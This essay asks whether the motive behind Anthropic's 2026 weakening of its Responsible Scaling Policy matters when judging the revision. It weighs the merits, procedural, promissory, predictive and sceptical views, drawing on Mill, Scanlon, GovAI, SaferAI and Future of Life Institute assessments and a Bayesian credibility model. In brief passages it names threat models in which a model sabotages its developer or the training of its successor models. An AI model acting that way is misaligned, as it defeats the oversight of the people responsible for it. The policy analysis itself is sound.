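# Does the Motive Behind a Weakened AI Safety Commitment Matter for Judging It?

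## What was changed, and what exactly is being judged

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for catastrophic risks and on the safeguards those risks require. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or sabotage the company that built it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and governments in California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish frameworks of some kind. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself remains voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

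The company did so on 24 February 2026, dropping a general promise to hold back models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI and xAI have loosened their frameworks too. A revision is a weakening if it requires less of the developer or leaves more to the developer's discretion. People who assess weakenings disagree about what to look at. Some consider only the new text and its likely effects. Others also ask why the company made the change, because they think bad faith may be evidence that its other promises are less reliable. Bad faith here means promising without intending to perform, changing a promise for a concealed reason, or giving a reason one does not hold. Much of this disagreement comes from people judging different things under one name, which is easier to see with the facts of the change in hand.

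### The promise of 2023 and its exception

Anthropic built the 2023 policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

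A scheme like this has to cover the case where a capability arrives before the safeguards do. Anthropic covered it with a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the promise explicit by publicly committing the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards would keep the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, opens with the same commitment.

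Anthropic has had to act on an "if" of this sort. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that a new model would give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The safeguards proved practical, so Anthropic never had to pause. The years up to 2026 therefore offer evidence that the policy led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but no evidence on whether it would have paused if necessary.

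The promise also had an escape clause from the start, meaning a term that lets a developer relax its safeguards under stated conditions, usually the conduct of competitors. In the 2023 text, the condition was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe looked imminent. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as it could. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the company set the bar much lower. The clause now applied if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, so it could lower its required safeguards if it acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to act.

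From 2024 onwards, then, an ordinary commercial rival could release Anthropic from its promise. This makes the February 2026 change smaller than a headline about a dropped pause suggests, but not trivial. Anthropic previously had to stop unless the clause's conditions were met, and it now has no duty to stop outside two narrow situations. It must still say so when it thinks some models are seriously dangerous in themselves, even if its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's.

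### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Up to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split that promise in two. One column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of anyone else. The next lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

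The gap between the columns is clearest in the row on models that could help a well-resourced team create a new biological weapon worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop even well-staffed attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It plans for itself to have protections at least as strong as its own existing level 3 protections, covering a wider range of uses, and to give policy advice to governments.

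Part of the pause commitment remains in an appendix. It depends on what competitors are doing and applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | Up to version 2.2 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
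| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument for safety | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match those of the competitors |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic invokes the escape clause | No promise to delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Anthropic's best judgement |

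Most of the weakening is in the bottom two rows, which are also the most likely to matter because developers know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The company kept its existing level 3 protections as a minimum. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report non-compliance, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a ban on contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

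The revision's additions are mostly disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power over board seats, must both approve.

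Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments and grades itself on. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. By its own assessment, it recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. So a non-binding target can produce work, at least where the work suits the company.

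### The version in force

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is in force. Anthropic still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December.

The later edits strengthened the policy in some respects and weakened it in others. In April the company added that it remains free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This offers more reassurance than constraint, since a company can pause without a policy that allows it. Later in April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, which is a real tightening. In July, citing the sensitivity of some of the material, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance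 receive the fully unredacted Risk Reports and required only that at least 200 employees receive them. This is a small weakening by the definition above.

Anthropic also rewrote the test for a highly capable model. The company now asks whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or whether the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the effective resources behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about eighty-one-fold in that time.

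Meeting that definition triggers both the compulsory external review and the surviving promises to delay. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress rather than anything it had observed in current models. A few days earlier, the evaluation group METR had reviewed the company's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

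Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down enough to be safe, but he still calls pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a further policy on the speed of research. An assessor should distinguish what Anthropic does from what it has bound itself to do. The release pause is good evidence about the company's conduct this winter, but it is voluntary and the company can end it at any time.

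### The reasons the company gave

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen and that the company was preparing for it.

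In the announcement, Anthropic gives a longer explanation with three reasons. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that it was high. Second, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the fifth and highest level of security is "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic itself recommends roughly level four for the industry. Anthropic says it could have defined the still-blank upper levels in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

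Staff who had pushed for the rewrite, speaking only for themselves, gave another reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in their view, done little good for anyone. Everyone involved in the assessment knew this, which created pressure to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. These staff did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but they wanted to remove the pressure.

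These reasons are compatible but have different implications. If every serious competitor accepted the same pause, the collective action problem would disappear and Anthropic would have grounds to restore its promise. But the worry about distorted assessments would remain, because any rigid trigger with a heavy penalty creates pressure to distort them.

### Revising a policy and violating it

A violation is conduct that breaks the framework in force at the time, while a revision changes the framework. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short of the letter. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out, which was a minor violation. It then revised the policy by extending the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer testing. Even if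 that reason is sound, a round of tests five months after the last would have broken the old policy but complies with the new one.

Some Anthropic employees defend version 3.0 by arguing that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. A serious violation would be to mislead readers in a Risk Report, to retaliate against someone who reported non-compliance, or to go ahead because of competitors' risks without the approvals that the policy requires. Changing the text through the proper procedure is none of these. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the changes. Anthropic (2023) was also open about the possibility of changes, and in the opening lines of the first version called the policy a public commitment to a framework "that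 will evolve over time".

Critics answer that most readers took the central promise to mean "we will not do this", not "we will not do this unless we first publish a new policy". Some employees had encouraged the stronger reading. In their view, a promise constrains very little if its maker can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep, so any real commitment includes an unspoken commitment not to change it when that happens. Defenders reply that revision was never that easy. The push for the new version took about a year inside the company, and the company made the change before it had reached the higher thresholds.

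The defenders are right that version 3.0 revised Anthropic's policy without violating it. Whether Anthropic kept faith with people who had relied on the policy is a separate question, and a change log cannot settle it.

### Motive, intention, stated rationale and excuse

People arguing about "the reason" for a change often confuse four notions. Suppose a developer drops its promise to let outsiders test every model before release.

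- The motive is the consideration that in fact moved the decision, whether or not anyone stated it. Example: outside testing was delaying product launches.
- The intention is what the developer means to do. Example: it plans to test in-house from now on and to release a model every month.
- The stated rationale is the reason that the developer gives in public. Example: "Outside testers lack the expertise that our newest models require."
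- An excuse admits a shortfall and asks for less blame. Example: "We skipped the outside test in March because our contractor withdrew a week before launch."

A stated rationale may be true and still not be the motive. A company might be right that outside testers lack the expertise, yet it would have dropped them anyway. People also act sincerely on bad arguments. Refuting a rationale therefore doesn't show what the motive was, nor does a discreditable motive refute the rationale. In everyday speech, "excuse" can also mean a pretext, a rationale that the speaker does not believe. Offering a pretext is a form of bad faith, whereas someone who offers an excuse in the first sense is at least admitting to something, so the two senses are best kept apart.

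### Three objects of judgement

The question of whether the motive matters is several questions, because someone judging a weakened framework may be judging the new policy, the act of weakening the framework, or the commitments that remain.

Judging the new policy means asking what it requires and how it affects the level of risk. Motive matters little to either question. A Risk Report is equally informative whether the company introduced it out of conscience or to please investors. Motive matters more where the wording is loose, because Anthropic will decide for itself what counts as a "strong argument" or a "significant lead", and why it chose those terms is a clue to how it will interpret them.

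Changing the policy is conduct towards the employees who joined because of the promise, and towards the officials or rival companies that took it as a model. In ordinary life, motive counts directly when we judge such conduct. A man who cancels a promised loan to a friend because his bank has failed treats the friend differently from a man who cancels because he wants to buy a nicer car, even though neither friend gets the money. Anyone judging this act will want to know whether the company gave its real reason, and whether that reason was good enough to release it from the promise.

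The remaining commitments are the promises still in the framework after the revision. We are judging their credibility, meaning how likely the company is to keep them when that means giving something up. The motive for the revision is evidence of this. Suppose Anthropic dropped the general pause because stopping alone achieves nothing while careless rivals race ahead. That reason does not apply to its promise to delay when it has a clear lead, since no rival is then close. If it instead dropped the pause because pausing costs money, the promise to delay looks less credible even though its wording is unchanged, because a delay while in the lead also costs money.

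At least one of Anthropic's own rules depends on the reason for a change. The company says it will strive not to lower the goals in its Roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but that changes reflecting a better understanding of the risks are acceptable. Anyone checking whether it has followed this rule has to ask why it lowered a goal.

The main positions in the dispute differ largely in which of these objects they put first:

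- On the merits view, an assessor should ask only whether the new policy is better or worse than the old one in its effects. GovAI, a research institute, leans this way, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, though it worries that other developers will use the change as a pretext.
- On the procedural view, a company that revises its policy by the published procedure has broken nothing, and its motives call for no special scrutiny.
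- On the promissory view, people relied on the pause commitment, and the reason for withdrawing it determines how badly Anthropic treated them.
- On the predictive view, motive matters exactly as far as it improves a forecast of what the company will do next.
- On the sceptical view, a promise that its maker can rewrite was never binding, whatever the motive behind the rewriting, and only law or outside enforcement would make it so.

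## Judging a revision by its text and effects alone

The merits view is the least demanding for an assessor, who needs only the old text, the new text and an estimate of what each would lead the company to do. People at Anthropic have asked for this kind of judgement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post about the rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) hopes that people will closely scrutinise whether revisions are "good on the merits", without a strong presumption that any loosening is bad. His colleague Drake Thomas predicted that too few critics would ask whether the new policy had good consequences, and he invited them to attack its vague Roadmap goals and the methods behind its Risk Reports.

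The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quotes Thomas, addressed the questions in separate posts. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026) discusses whether Anthropic had broken promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), published two days later, evaluates version 3.0 as if it were a new document.

### Why leave the motive out

Commitments with the same wording impose the same duties. Suppose two developers each replace a promise of outside testing with a promise to test in-house and publish the results within thirty days of release. One feared that outside testers would leak its secrets, and the other wanted faster launches. If either has published nothing after thirty days, it has broken its promise, whatever its reason for the change.

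Legal enforcement also starts from the text. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Whoever applies that law will have to establish what the framework required. (Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the fines may never touch the Responsible Scaling Policy.)

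Motives are also hard to verify, because outsiders did not hear the board discuss the policy. Assessors who disagree about what the policy requires can cite a clause, but they may have no evidence of why the company wrote it.

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. If a miners' union that wants higher pay warns that a shaft is full of gas, testing the air will show whether the union is right. Anthropic likewise benefits if people accept that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful developers, but whether that is true depends on how close those developers are and what they would do with the lead.

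These arguments are not equally strong. The point about duties establishes what a company owes under its new text. The point about verification shows only that weak evidence of motive deserves little weight, which is no reason to ignore a leaked memo or sworn testimony. The point about interest applies only to arguments that outsiders can check, which excludes much of what a company tells the public.

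### Mill and Scanlon on motive

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this position in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. In Mill's view, the motive bears on the worth of the agent but not on the morality of the act.

A clergyman, John Llewelyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered in a footnote to a later edition that the tyrant's act differs from an ordinary rescuer's, as well as his motive, because the rescue is the first step of the torture. Mill therefore distinguished the intention from the motive, which he took to be the feeling that makes the agent want to act. The intention counts towards the morality of the act, but the motive counts only if it changes what the agent does.

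An assessor who follows Mill must therefore look at a company's plans as well as its words. A developer that drops outside testing and plans to build a better team in-house is acting differently from one that plans to stop testing, even if both delete the same sentence. Mill also allowed that motive matters a great deal to our opinion of the agent, especially when it reveals a lasting disposition to act in useful or harmful ways. This is a large concession when the agent is an AI developer, which will keep making decisions.

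In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon imagines an air force commander who asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Scanlon thinks it would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander would be aiming at. The answer should depend on the military value of the raid, the number of deaths and the alternatives, which are the same whatever the commander intends. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect disagree, because they hold that a harm one aims at is harder to justify than a harm one merely foresees.

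Scanlon still gives an agent's reasons several roles, and each has a counterpart in the Anthropic case:

- **Permissibility.** Whether Anthropic was free to withdraw the pause commitment depends mainly on what the withdrawal would do and what the company owed to people who had relied on it. Its reasons change the answer only in special cases, for example where people were entitled to its sincerity. If Anthropic had made the promise in 2023 without intending to keep it, it would have wronged them from the start.
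- **Meaning.** An employee who took her job because of the promise may think Anthropic was free to withdraw it, and still resent a withdrawal for profit more than one made in the belief that pausing would do harm. The reason affects what the act says about how the company regards her.
- **Prediction.** Someone's reasons for one decision are evidence of what they will do next. They matter here in the way a weather forecast matters, without making the act itself any better or worse.

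Someone who judges a revision only by its text and effects can let the people affected decide what it means. They will find it harder to avoid predicting what the company will do, because most of the revision's effects lie in the future and depend on the company's actions.

### GovAI's analysis of version 3.0

GovAI published one of the most careful applications of this method, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who speak for themselves rather than for the institute. They check whether Anthropic's stated rationale holds up as an argument, without asking whether it was the real motive.

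They begin with the texts. Beyond the loss of the pause commitment, they notice that Anthropic reversed its starting point for future safeguards, from a demanding level that it might lower to a modest one that it might raise. They also list changes that drew less attention:

- The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company promised to explain, once a model crossed it, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and the promise.
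- The old policy described safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities. The new one does so for one.
- Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, and did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- Anthropic added the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage the training or use of its successors. It also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, if it could do so at similar cost.

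They expect the removal of the pause commitment to make releases without adequate safeguards more likely, because the commitment had made such releases more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, and they doubt that anyone would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway. They worry that other developers will loosen their own commitments without adopting the new disclosures. Those disclosures also rest largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. On the positive side, the Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to proceed. When they wrote, no other leading developer was doing this in a structured way.

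Their first reaction was "rather negative", and their view improved as they studied the details. Part of the reason was the value they found in the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They also compared three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, at the price of falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, say why, and offer something else. They preferred the last.

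This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on more than the text. Version 3.0 clearly offers less protection than the old policy as written. The loss is smaller when version 3.0 is compared with the old policy as Anthropic would probably have applied it. Williams and Freund say they were less concerned partly because they already thought a pause unlikely, which is a forecast about the company.

The argument also considers too few options. The two authors propose commitments that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could have dropped the general pause and adopted these as well. So even if version 3.0 is better than a promise the company would not have kept, it may not have been the best revision available.

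The same difficulty appears in their paragraph on trust. They report that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause commitment was binding, and that some now doubt its new commitments as a result. They reply that they largely agree with Anthropic's justification, and that rebuilding trust will depend on whether the company follows through. But a good reason for withdrawing one promise does not show that the company will keep the next. Waiting to see is a reasonable policy for a researcher, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide this year how far to rely on the company.

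### Scoring successive versions

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI make the method more systematic. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process, and the four areas count equally.

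A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The researchers publish the supporting passages and their reasons for all 780 scores. The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic's version 2.2, with a median of 18%.

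Because the criteria stay fixed, a revision's effects can be seen in particular scores. Google DeepMind revised its framework while Stelling and colleagues were at work. The company had previously committed to updating its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing and new threat models. After the revision, it wrote that it "may" update them if monitoring after release made this necessary. It also replaced the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Each change lowered at least one score. A revision by xAI lost marks for similar reasons.

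The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They observe that without a log of reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments, and that this matters particularly when a change comes close to a high-stakes release. Anthropic published version 3.0 too late for them to score it, but they cite it as a change that came with extensive public reasoning. However, their criteria measure what a framework contains, so even an excellent explanation would not restore the marks lost when a commitment is removed.

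Under the same rules, version 3.0 would probably lose marks for turning firm commitments into recommendations. It might gain some for external review, since all twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The researchers acknowledge two limits to the scores. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, so a company can do well even if it sets its danger threshold far too high. They also don't reflect whether a company follows its framework. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's properties.

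The meaning of a low score also depends on the purpose of frameworks. Loose wording may be appropriate if they are meant to help a company learn to manage new risks, but it is a serious defect if they are meant to let regulators and the public hold the company to account. An assessor can choose a purpose without knowing anyone's motive, but should state which one they chose.

### Expert grades and the retreat from pausing

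The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. None of the indicators concerns a company's motive for changing a commitment, and none is devoted to whether it has weakened one. Seven outside experts relied on published evidence and on survey answers from the companies that replied. They gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. One area, safety frameworks, has four indicators that follow SaferAI's scheme.

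The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments".

Anthropic nevertheless received the highest grade for its framework, and its overall grade was the same as in the previous edition. A company can weaken the best framework in the industry and still have the best one. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no weights, so a reader cannot tell how much weakening the framework lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

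| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (version 2.2) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The experts also found that reassuring public statements by the leadership of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what these companies do. This judgement about credibility goes beyond the text of the commitments, but it is based on behaviour and does not require a theory of anyone's motives.

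### Does it matter who profits?

Some critics thought participants in the debate about version 3.0 were too polite about money. Senior Anthropic employees own stakes that have made them very rich, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of the debate took place, wrote that employees who had vouched for the old policy "benefitted hugely" from doing so and were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. These critics thought the discussion should have started from the fact that the people explaining why Anthropic did not need to pause would lose a fortune if it paused.

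The objection is right about only some of what they said. Karnofsky argues, for instance, that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, so a company that falls behind by pausing may make a general slowdown less likely. Anyone can test that argument against the history of arms control or industrial standards. Replying only that Karnofsky is rich is an ad hominem fallacy, because it attacks him instead of answering his argument.

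He also makes statements that outsiders have to take on trust. He says the revision was not a response to high catastrophic risk from current models, or to a recent discovery that strong regulation was unlikely, and that for him it was mainly about fixing design flaws. He says he has a private document describing when he would favour a unilateral pause. His interest matters here, because a person with a large stake in the company might say such things whether or not they were true. His statements should therefore carry less weight than they would coming from someone with nothing to gain.

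Discounted testimony still counts as evidence, and some testimony should be discounted less. Thomas, for example, had nothing obvious to gain when he conceded that many employees had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that he was among those who had acted poorly.

Anthropic treats conflicts of interest as a problem when it chooses outside reviewers. Karnofsky wants them to have no equity in the company and "a broad lack of any connections" that could create a conflict or look like one. One reason is that reviewers would comment publicly on confidential material, so others would find it hard to dispute what they say. By the same standard, readers should be cautious about what Anthropic's employees report from inside the company.

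The people who grade the companies have interests and convictions too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's scoring with 24%. SaferAI's researchers disclose this, and sceptics can read the reasons for every mark they gave G42. The institute's experts explain their grades only in brief comments, so readers have to rely more on the experts' judgement, which makes the experts' outlook matter more.

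A financial stake is weak evidence of motive by itself, because almost any loosening saves a developer money, including the removal of a rule that did no good. It is more useful as a reason to examine who makes the decisions. Companies in banking or nuclear power commonly separate the people who assess risks from those who profit from taking them. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve AI companies made no provision for internal audit. An assessor can therefore take account of the financial stake without accusing anyone, by checking whether the new text gives people who do not own shares a real say in decisions.

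### Where the text runs out

Judging a revision by its text and effects alone works best on clauses with definite content. For example, a hospital might let patients go home after surgery once they have gone 48 hours without a fever, or it might let them go when the doctor judges that they are well enough. An outsider with some medical knowledge can evaluate the 48-hour rule without knowing the hospital's doctors. The other rule may be excellent or dangerous, depending on how skilled the doctors are and whether the hospital pays them a bonus for each bed they free.

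Much of version 3.0 resembles the doctor's rule, since it often calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low and leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as one. Mowshowitz tried to judge it as a new document and concluded that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". In his view, a company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself that the risk is low. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. He grants that giving the decision to a government would also be dangerous, since officials could use a veto over releases as leverage for other ends.

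Karnofsky largely accepts the description. He did not design the policy to improve a company where nobody values safety, and he thinks nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write rules that would. In his view, frameworks get most of their impact from people inside the company who take them seriously. If so, his request to judge revisions on the merits is harder to meet than it sounds, because an assessor cannot estimate a policy's effect without forming a view of the people who apply it.

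An assessor can still check the text for who makes each decision, whether the company must publish its reasons, and whether anyone outside can object before a release. Past conduct is also evidence, though in Anthropic's case it is mixed. The company switched on its level 3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that the danger was real. But Mowshowitz thought that by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic was mostly going ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

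Many of the people who judged that the policy should be rewritten will also judge what counts as a strong argument. Their reasons for rewriting it are a clue to how they will apply the new wording, so an assessor who refuses to consider the motive ignores evidence about the policy's effects.

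## How a motive can change the credibility of the commitments that remain

The strength of that clue depends on how differently each kind of company would behave. An observer cannot see a company's private deliberations, but can ask which kind of company would have been more likely to do what this one did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, turns the answer into a number. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI developer.

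### Two kinds of company

Suppose a company is either steadfast, meaning it tries to keep its promises even when they hurt its business, or convenience-driven, meaning it keeps them only until they do. An observer is initially 60% confident that the company is steadfast. Even a steadfast company sometimes finds a commitment unworkable, so the observer gives a steadfast company a 30% chance of weakening one, compared with 90% for a convenience-driven company.

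Of 100 companies that look like this one from outside, 60 would be steadfast, and 18 of those would weaken a commitment. The other 40 would be convenience-driven, and 36 of those would weaken one. Only 18 of the 54 companies that weaken a commitment, or one in three, would therefore be steadfast. The weakening alone lowers the probability that the company is steadfast from 0.60 to 0.33, before anyone learns the motive.

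Then a leaked memo shows that revenue decided the matter. The observer thinks that, among companies that have weakened a commitment, a convenience-driven one is five times as likely to have produced such a memo. Bayes' rule is simplest here in the form of odds. The odds that the company is steadfast began at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The weakening multiplies them by 0.3/0.9 and the memo by 1/5:

1.5 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.1

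Odds of one to ten equal a probability of about 0.09. Some doubt remains because a steadfast company might also drop a promise for money in a desperate year.

The credibility of a promise depends on how likely each kind of company is to keep it. Suppose a steadfast company keeps a promise that is hard to keep with probability 0.8, and a convenience-driven company does so with probability 0.2. If *p* is the probability that the company is steadfast, the credibility of the promise is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). The last column below shows a promise that is easy to keep, which a steadfast company keeps with probability 0.95 and a convenience-driven one with probability 0.90.

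| Stage | Probability that the company is steadfast | Credibility of a costly promise | Credibility of a cheap promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the weakening | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| After the weakening | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| After evidence that revenue decided it | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The loss equals the fall in *p* multiplied by the gap between the two kinds of company, so a bad motive hardly matters when the gap is small. An observer who learns that Anthropic had the worst possible motive can still expect it to run its anonymous reporting channel, which is little burden to the company.

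The same calculation can also raise a company's credibility. Suppose the memo had instead shown that the directors dropped the commitment because it gave staff a reason to misjudge risks, and that a steadfast company was three times as likely to have produced such a memo. The odds would return to 1.5 and the credibility of a costly promise to 0.56. Someone who counts the weakening but ignores evidence about the motive can therefore be too harsh as easily as too lenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted stated commitments because of what companies did, which is the kind of evidence in the table's second row. The calculation uses reasons only for prediction, one of the uses Scanlon described, so a low number is a forecast of the company's conduct and doesn't determine whether the company is to blame.

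### Reasons that any company would give

Most of what a company says about its motives is much weaker evidence than a leaked memo. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February change by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". A steadfast company that had come to believe this would say so, but so would a convenience-driven company that wanted a respectable reason. If both would do so with probability 0.9, the statement multiplies the odds by one, and *p* stays at 0.33. Kaplan may well be right about pausing, but his statement doesn't help readers tell whether Anthropic is steadfast or convenience-driven.

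A stated rationale is informative to the extent that an untrustworthy company would be reluctant to give it. For example, in a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post about the rewrite, Karnofsky says Anthropic should balance risk reduction against business needs in a fairly normal way, and not treat business needs as having "approximately no value" compared with risk reduction. Otherwise, he thinks, the company would stop being competitive and other developers would not copy its practices. A company concerned only with its image would probably have cut that footnote.

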